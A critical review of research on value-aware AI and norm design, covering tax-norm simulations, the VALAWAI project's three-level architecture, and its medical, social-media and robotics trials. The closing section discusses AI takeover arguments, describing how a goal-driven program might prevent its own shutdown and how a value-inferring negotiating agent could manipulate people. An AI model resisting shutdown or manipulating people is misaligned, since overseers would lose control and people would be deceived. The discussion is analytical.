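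In 2023 Serramia and other colleagues partly justified the link between norms and values, which Montes and Sierra had criticised as unsupported, by deriving it from judgements of actions. For each value, they rate how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and to skip it, each from -1 to 1. An obligation to act promotes the value by half the difference between the ratings. For example, clearing litter from one's path might rate 0.8 for civility and skipping it 0, while for timeliness clearing it rates -0.5 and skipping it 0.5. The obligation to clear it then scores 0.4 for civility and -0.5 for timeliness. If civility counts double, the total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clear all visible litter scores 0 and permission to kick it aside scores -1, so the method selects the obligation to clear only the litter in one's path.

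This makes the link explicit, but the calculation still doesn't depend on whether the obligation leads to cleaner streets. The same researchers applied the method to survey answers about divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The recommended norms permitted both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibited both in Albania. The calculation reflects what respondents thought of divorce, but not what a ban would do to people in bad marriages. A simulation could include those people if the designer had a credible model of Albanian family life. Without such a model, the simulation would only reproduce the designer's assumptions, whereas a survey at least provides evidence of what respondents think.

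The methods also suit different kinds of rules. Montes and Sierra point out that their own search starts with a fixed family of norms and adjusts the numbers in them, while Serramia and colleagues choose among finished norms. Selection therefore suits a decision such as whether to require a passport, and synthesis suits setting a tax rate.

### Agents that respond to the rules

The biggest gap in the tax simulation is that its agents make no decisions. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason, and the dependence is probably very strong. Under the fairness code, the average wealth of the richest group falls from 90 to 44 in the first step, while that of the middle group rises from 50 to 92. Rich agents who could choose would hide some wealth to count as middle class.

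Agents don't work in this society either, and only money in the common fund earns a return, so high taxes make everyone richer overall. If the state took all of everybody's wealth at every step, shared it out equally and caught half the evaders, the code would score about 0.91 for equality, which is enough to end the search. The method could be used with more realistic agents, but the published numbers are very weak evidence of how people or competent software would behave under these taxes.

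The group has approached the problem through game theory. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, developed a framework for describing the rules and other factors that shape social interactions. *A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Montes, 2021) turns it into a formal language. A designer describes a situation and its rules, and a program converts the description into a game tree, which contains every move open to each player. The program then computes the game's equilibria. The designer can change a rule and run the program again to see how the players' best moves change. The examples include a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Ostrom's fishing game. The tax simulation misses these changes in the players' best moves, but the game-theoretic method captures them only if the designer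 knows the players' payoffs and the players choose as game theory assumes, and the host of an open platform can't count on either condition.

*Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) simulates poverty policy in Barcelona with agents that also make choices. Each agent has needs such as food, shelter and friendship, which become more urgent over time. For every available action, the agent multiplies the satisfaction it expects for each need by the urgency of the need and the importance of that kind of need, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. Suppose food has an urgency of 0.8 and friendship 0.4, and both are equally important. If shopping fully satisfies the need for food, it scores 0.8. If going out fully satisfies the need for friendship and 0.3 of the need for food, it scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64, so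 the agent goes shopping if it can afford to. Shopping lowers the urgency of food to 0.3. Going out then scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 and shopping scores 0.3, so the agent goes out.

With help from specialised NGOs, Aguilera and colleagues classified real or proposed policies by whether they discriminate against the poor. They found that the discriminatory policies were associated with greater inequality. This result partly follows from which policies they compared. The non-discriminatory ones include monthly payments of 700 or 735 and a home for homeless people, while the discriminatory ones include fines for sleeping on the street. Giving poor agents money reduces inequality whether or not discrimination plays any role. A fairer test would compare policies that cost the same and differ only in how they treat the poor. The researchers also tuned the agents' behaviour by hand and modelled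 the city as a ten-by-ten grid with facilities placed at random.

In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes proposes that agents help choose their own norms. A human would define each value as a goal, with a threshold for how far the agent must satisfy it. An agent with a low threshold for equality, for example, would act only when the Gini index was high. The agents would predict the outcomes of possible norms and agree on a set by voting, argument or negotiation. They could also decide when to break a norm. Osman describes a related mechanism based on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. It lets an agent assess a norm by other agents' values as well as its own, which could eventually help agents negotiate. But an agent can also use its predictions of what others will accept to get norms adopted that favor itself, so the mechanism doesn't guarantee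 a fair agreement.

Even norms that everyone accepts may not suit the system for long. Montes and Sierra describe their method as off-line, meaning it fixes the norms before the system runs. They also write that off-line design cannot successfully regulate open systems, where participants come and go. Yet open platforms are the main reason for working on norms instead of on the agents.

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) assume that both norms and values keep changing. They want organisations to monitor the gap between the two and revise the norms when it becomes too large. Compliance rates alone are a poor measure of this gap, since people may obey out of conviction or fear. Violations can also be informative. One person without a mask on a train may mean nothing, but if most passengers ignore the mask rule, it may no longer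 fit their values. In the tax simulation, by contrast, evasion is punished but never treated as a sign that the norms need revising.

Ajmeri and colleagues warn that people lose trust in norms that change too slowly and can't coordinate when norms change too quickly. They call for models for finding a sustainable pace of change, and for ways to detect when a gradual loss of support turns into mass disobedience. Their paper is a research agenda with no experiments. A platform that reran Montes and Sierra's search whenever its users changed would still need an up-to-date model of how those users respond to rules.

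## The VALAWAI project and its trials in medicine, social media and robotics

While Montes and Sierra's tax rules act on agents from outside, VALAWAI puts values inside an AI system to control how its parts work together. The European Innovation Council funds the project through Pathfinder, its EU programme for early-stage research, and lists a contribution of 3,926,432 euros. CSIC, the Spanish National Research Council, coordinates it through the Barcelona institute.

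VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements* lists five other partners. Hospital del Mar's research institute in Barcelona works on the medical trial and on models of moral thinking, and Sony leads the work on social media. Ghent University and the Italian Institute of Technology study robots, while Studio Stelluti publicises the results. The partners promise a software toolbox for value-aware AI and demonstrations in all three areas, according to *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database.

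The Hospital del Mar Medical Research Institute (2022) announced the award in April 2022. The partners' second progress report, *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* on CORDIS, covers October 2023 to March 2025. In mid-2026 the European Innovation Council said the project was nearing its final phase, with real-world validation among the remaining tasks. CORDIS lists 13 deliverables, including two versions of the toolbox, but no final report.

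### What counts as awareness

Sierra, in *Máquinas que saben lo que importa* ("Machines that know what matters", 2026), gives the project's working definition. A system is aware of something, such as a value, in a particular context if it meets three conditions:

- It has access to a computational representation of the thing.
- The representation is coherent, sound and free of critical ambiguities.
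- The system can express the representation in terms that people understand.

This definition is easy to satisfy. A spreadsheet that calculates the Gini index and displays the formula would arguably be aware of equality. Unlike Osman's definition of value awareness, this one doesn't require the system to act on the value. It also doesn't require the representation to match what people mean by the value, so a clear and consistent formula for the wrong idea of fairness would meet the conditions.

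In the talk *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues at Sony (2025) propose a way to measure access. They use conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing one input reduces uncertainty about a component's output when the other inputs are already known. If a component receives a patient's pain score from two sources that always agree, the second source adds nothing, so its measure is zero. Repeating the calculation for every connection shows where information makes a difference. A high measure doesn't show that the information is correct or that anyone could understand it.

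### The three levels of the RGNW

The project's architecture is the Reflective Global Neuronal Workspace (RGNW). It builds on a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised regions. The RGNW has three levels of software modules, which all run at the same time:

- **C0** reacts. Its modules take in data from the world and carry out actions.
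- **C1** deliberates. Its modules combine the data, make predictions and propose actions.
- **C2** reflects. It holds the values in symbolic form, monitors the other levels and can activate, block or redirect the connections between their modules.

Sierra compares C2 to a personal electronic institution. C2 can stop a proposal before it reaches the modules that act, much as an auction platform rejects an invalid bid, without any change to the modules' code. But someone must build the modules and connect them to C2, so the RGNW requires access to an agent's internals, which the operator of an open platform lacks. It therefore suits a hospital's own software much better than a marketplace where outsiders supply the programs.

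### One patient, from data to advice

The medical trial centres on a scale that Hospital del Mar uses to agree on how intensively to treat a patient, especially near the end of life. Level 1 allows all measures that could prolong life, level 3 excludes intensive care, level 4 focuses on controlling symptoms and level 5 allows only comfort care.

*Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old patient at level 4 with complex chronic disease, high frailty, no social support and an expected survival of less than six months. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to improve comfort, although the record lists the procedure as not useful. The doctors who labelled the case judged that the procedure promoted autonomy and beneficence (benefit to the patient) but demoted non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.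 They also marked it as good for pain control and quality of life but bad for cost efficiency. They thought the patient should have been at level 3.

The doctors labelled this case by hand, but Sierra's account of the architecture shows how the RGNW would handle it. C0 would take in the patient's age, frailty and other details. C1 would predict how the patient would fare with and without the catheter and check which actions were feasible. C2 would then compare each action with the four principles and adjust the connections in C1 so that only actions consistent with the principles reached C0. C0 would pass these to the doctor as suggestions.

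The catheter promotes two principles and demotes two, and Sierra doesn't give a rule for what C2 should do in such conflicts. If C2 blocks any action that demotes a principle, the doctor never sees the option he or she chose. If it blocks only actions that demote all four, it will rarely block anything.

The 2024 paper avoids the problem because its tool would only report how an action affects each value and leave the judgement to the doctor. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* describes something in between, a tool that recommends some of the doctor's proposed actions, advises against others and explains why. Advising against an action is different from silently removing it, because the doctor can overrule the advice but can't reconsider an option that is no longer shown.

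### Learning what doctors mean by the principles

C2 needs a formula for each principle. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, first tried to write the formulas with three doctors over several months in 2023 and 2024. For beneficence and non-maleficence, they compare the patient's condition before and after treatment. The simplest version adds up the improvements:

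*f* = sum of (*c* − *c′*) over all relevant criteria

Here *c* is the level of a criterion before treatment and *c′* is its level afterwards, coded so that lower is better. If pain falls from 3 to 1 and frailty rises from 2 to 3, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the treatment promotes the value.

The researchers list the same patient criteria for both principles. If both principles used this simple sum, their results would always be the same, which contradicts the catheter case. The formulas must therefore differ in which criteria they include or how they use them, and the researchers hoped to learn the differences from a larger group of doctors and nurses.

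Autonomy depends on duties instead of outcomes. The three doctors settled on the duties to inform patients, respect their wishes and not coerce them. The study's variables record whether the patient understood the instructions, received information about the treatments and decided freely, but not whether anyone respected the decision. A formula built from these variables could therefore assign the highest autonomy score to a treatment that a well-informed patient had refused. The researchers found no variables for justice, partly because judging it requires comparing a patient's treatment with that of similar patients.

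The study design starts with 75 real cases. Five professionals review 15 each and identify actions that might promote one principle while demoting another. The researchers then vary the relevant details to produce about 150 realistic synthetic cases. Ten doctors and nurses assess these in two rounds:

1. Each participant sees 15 cases with the diagnosis and predicts how a given action would change the patient's condition.
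2. Each participant sees 45 other cases, with a colleague's predictions but no diagnosis, and marks whether the action promotes, demotes or doesn't affect each principle. "Don't know" is also an option.

Each case gets three opinions in the second round, which makes 450 answers per principle. The researchers expect the diagnosis to be irrelevant once a doctor knows the patient's general condition, but they can't really test this because nobody who judges the values sees the diagnosis. The formulas would also be based on predicted outcomes, not on what happened to real patients.

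An evolutionary search then looks for the formula that best fits the answers. It builds candidates from the variables, whole numbers and the four arithmetic operations, and scores them by

fit − λ × number of operations

where λ sets the penalty for complexity. Suppose fit is minus the average error and λ is 0.02. A formula with two operations and an average error of 0.30 scores -0.34. One with eight operations and an error of 0.25 scores -0.41, so the simpler formula wins. This keeps the result readable enough for a doctor to dispute. As printed, the rules also let a formula include the doctor's own answer, and the best formula would then simply repeat that answer. This is presumably a slip.

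The search can also hide disagreement among the doctors, because it favours the majority's judgement. If two doctors mark an action as promoting a principle (1) and the third marks it as demoting it (-1), a formula that gives 1 has a total error of 2, while one that gives 0 has a total error of 3. The paper reports neither how far the doctors agreed, which would show how serious this problem is, nor any learned formulas. In 2025, Osman still described the study as ongoing.

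Other researchers learn values from choices instead of ratings. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses preferences between options and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. Choices are often easier to collect than ratings but harder to interpret. A doctor who chooses the catheter may think it is harmless or that comfort outweighs the harm, and the 2026 method has to distinguish between these explanations. In the Barcelona questionnaire, doctors answer about each principle directly, but their answers don't show how they weigh the principles against each other.

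### From single actions to whole protocols

Once the system can score actions, the researchers want it to score the hospital's rules, or norms. In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2024 proposal, a norm that requires or permits an action promotes whatever values the action promotes, and a norm that forbids the action demotes them. An obligation counts at least as much as a permission. A protocol's score combines the scores of its norms, though the researchers had not yet decided how. Osman mentions another method, a multi-objective Markov decision process, which models treatment as a series of decisions with uncertain results and keeps a separate score for each principle.

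Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, propose an algorithm that writes the protocol. It learns from labelled cases how far each action is likely to serve each principle. For each type of patient, it then drops any action that scores worse than another on every principle, the test that Riad and colleagues applied to tax codes. Suppose surgery scores 0.8 for beneficence and -0.4 for non-maleficence, medication scores 0.3 and 0.1, and doing nothing scores -0.5 and 0. Medication beats doing nothing on both principles, so the algorithm drops doing nothing. The doctor then chooses between surgery and medication, and the chosen treatment becomes obligatory for that type of patient.

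The researchers write that the resulting protocol is aligned with all the bioethical values "by construction", but this doesn't follow. Surgery scores below zero for non-maleficence, which by their definition means it demotes that value. An action passes the comparison if no alternative is better across all the values, even if every available action is bad. Their paper contains no experiment and leaves the analysis of Hospital del Mar's protocols to future work.

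In December 2024, CSIC registered a software library for calculating value alignment, and CORDIS lists a first version of the medical tools among the project's deliverables. Sierra writes that researchers have developed a "value compass" for clinical decisions at Hospital del Mar and Hospital San Pablo. He doesn't say how many doctors have used it or whether it has changed any decisions.

### Moral values on Italian Twitter

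The social media work made more progress with real data. Sony's researchers used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral judgements into pairs such as care and harm, fairness and cheating, and loyalty and betrayal. Prevedello and colleagues analysed tweets from Italian news sources and political organisations, and retweets and quotes as well. These accounts drew about 95% of online engagement between 2018 and 2022.

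The team built two methods for detecting moral values in a tweet. One, a deep-learning model, was very accurate but worked only on the topics in its training data. The other looked for patterns of meaning associated with particular values, so it could handle new topics. It seldom found a value where there was none (high specificity) but missed many that were there (low sensitivity). The talk doesn't include the accuracy figures.

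The researchers then used the detected values to help sort accounts into groups, which separated viewpoints on immigration more finely, according to the project's CORDIS report. The result suggests that moral language contains useful information about political divisions. It doesn't establish what people privately value, since a politician may talk about loyalty because it wins votes.

Sony's team also built a prototype website that shows the state of public debate, including how toxic it is. A browser plug-in, still only planned in February 2025, would show users how closely a post matches their moral profile and recommend posts from the other side that they might receive well. The most important question for the project's aims is whether the plug-in would reduce polarisation, and answering it would require an experiment with users.

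Sierra presents the Twitter analysis as an application of the RGNW. C0 receives the tweets, C1 classifies them, and C2 corrects the classifications where necessary. He reports that progressive users cluster around care and fairness, and conservative users around authority and loyalty. Moral foundations theory predicts this pattern, so the result is some evidence that the classifier works. Sierra does not report a comparison of the results with C2 switched on and off, which would be needed to show that C2 contributes anything.

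### A robot for older people

Researchers at Ghent University work on robots that talk with people at home. They connected a large language model to a camera so that a Furhat robot, a talking head with an animated face, could respond to what it saw as well as what it heard. The project's CORDIS report describes six interactions. These are enough to show that the system runs and to find some of its mistakes, but too few to support general conclusions about users. The experiment also dealt with vision rather than respect for human values.

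Sierra describes a more ambitious robot for older people that uses a language model for conversation and the RGNW to protect values such as dignity and privacy. If someone repeats a story, for example, C2 should steer the robot away from a reply that would make the person feel ignored. He says the system can detect when conversation moves from hobbies and routines to personal memories or health, which he interprets as a sign of growing trust. He doesn't report the number of participants or compare the robot with one that lacks C2. The change of subject is also ambiguous evidence of success, because the system is supposed to protect privacy and users who trust a robot more tell it more private information.

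Sierra says that the three applications have validated the architecture and calls them proofs of concept, "not mere prototypes". He reports no error rates, user numbers or controlled comparisons for any of them. He also argues that engineers shouldn't decide the ethics of AI on their own, citing an experiment in which about 65% of psychopaths in a Catalan prison would have killed a healthy but annoying person to save five patients with the organs, an option that most people reject.

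### Consciousness and extinction risk

In the chapter, Sierra also distinguishes awareness, in the working sense above, from consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain. He argues that an AI system needs only awareness to behave acceptably. He adopts the view that an entity matters morally in its own right if it is conscious or sentient (able to feel things as good or bad). He holds that current AI systems are neither, so switching one off raises no ethical problem. Other philosophers, he acknowledges, use criteria such as intelligence or social relationships, which would make the moral status of advanced AI more debatable.

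Sierra says he will argue that AI will not become conscious, but his argument mostly concerns present systems. He also notes that scientists and philosophers define consciousness in dozens of competing ways, which makes a confident prediction harder to defend. The project's official description in CORDIS is less carefully worded and promises "an architecture for consciousness".

He dismisses warnings of human extinction on related grounds. He says they are based on the assumption that AI will become conscious and will conclude that the world would work better without people. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example and suggests that economic interests may be behind such warnings.

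Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on consciousness. He argues that a highly capable system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A system that maximises paperclip production could destroy humanity without hating anyone, because people are in the way or made of useful material. Stuart Russell, whose call for "provably aligned" AI the Barcelona group adopted, likewise argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger lies in machines' competence, not their consciousness.

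Sierra's reasoning supports this reply. A machine that can behave well without consciousness can presumably behave badly without it too. He writes that an AI system is indifferent to whether it is running or achieves its goal. Even if it feels nothing, a program that chooses the actions most likely to achieve a goal may prevent a shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. His chapter also describes a negotiating agent that infers the other side's values and adapts its arguments to them, such as by appealing more to loyalty when that works. That ability would be just as useful for manipulation, and it requires no inner experience.

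None of this proves that extinction is likely. A sceptic can argue that AI will never become capable enough, or that people will be able to control its goals. VALAWAI's research is relevant to the second argument because C2 is an attempt at such control. However, its trials involve advice to doctors, the analysis of tweets and conversations with robots, and do not include systems whose goals would be served by evading C2.
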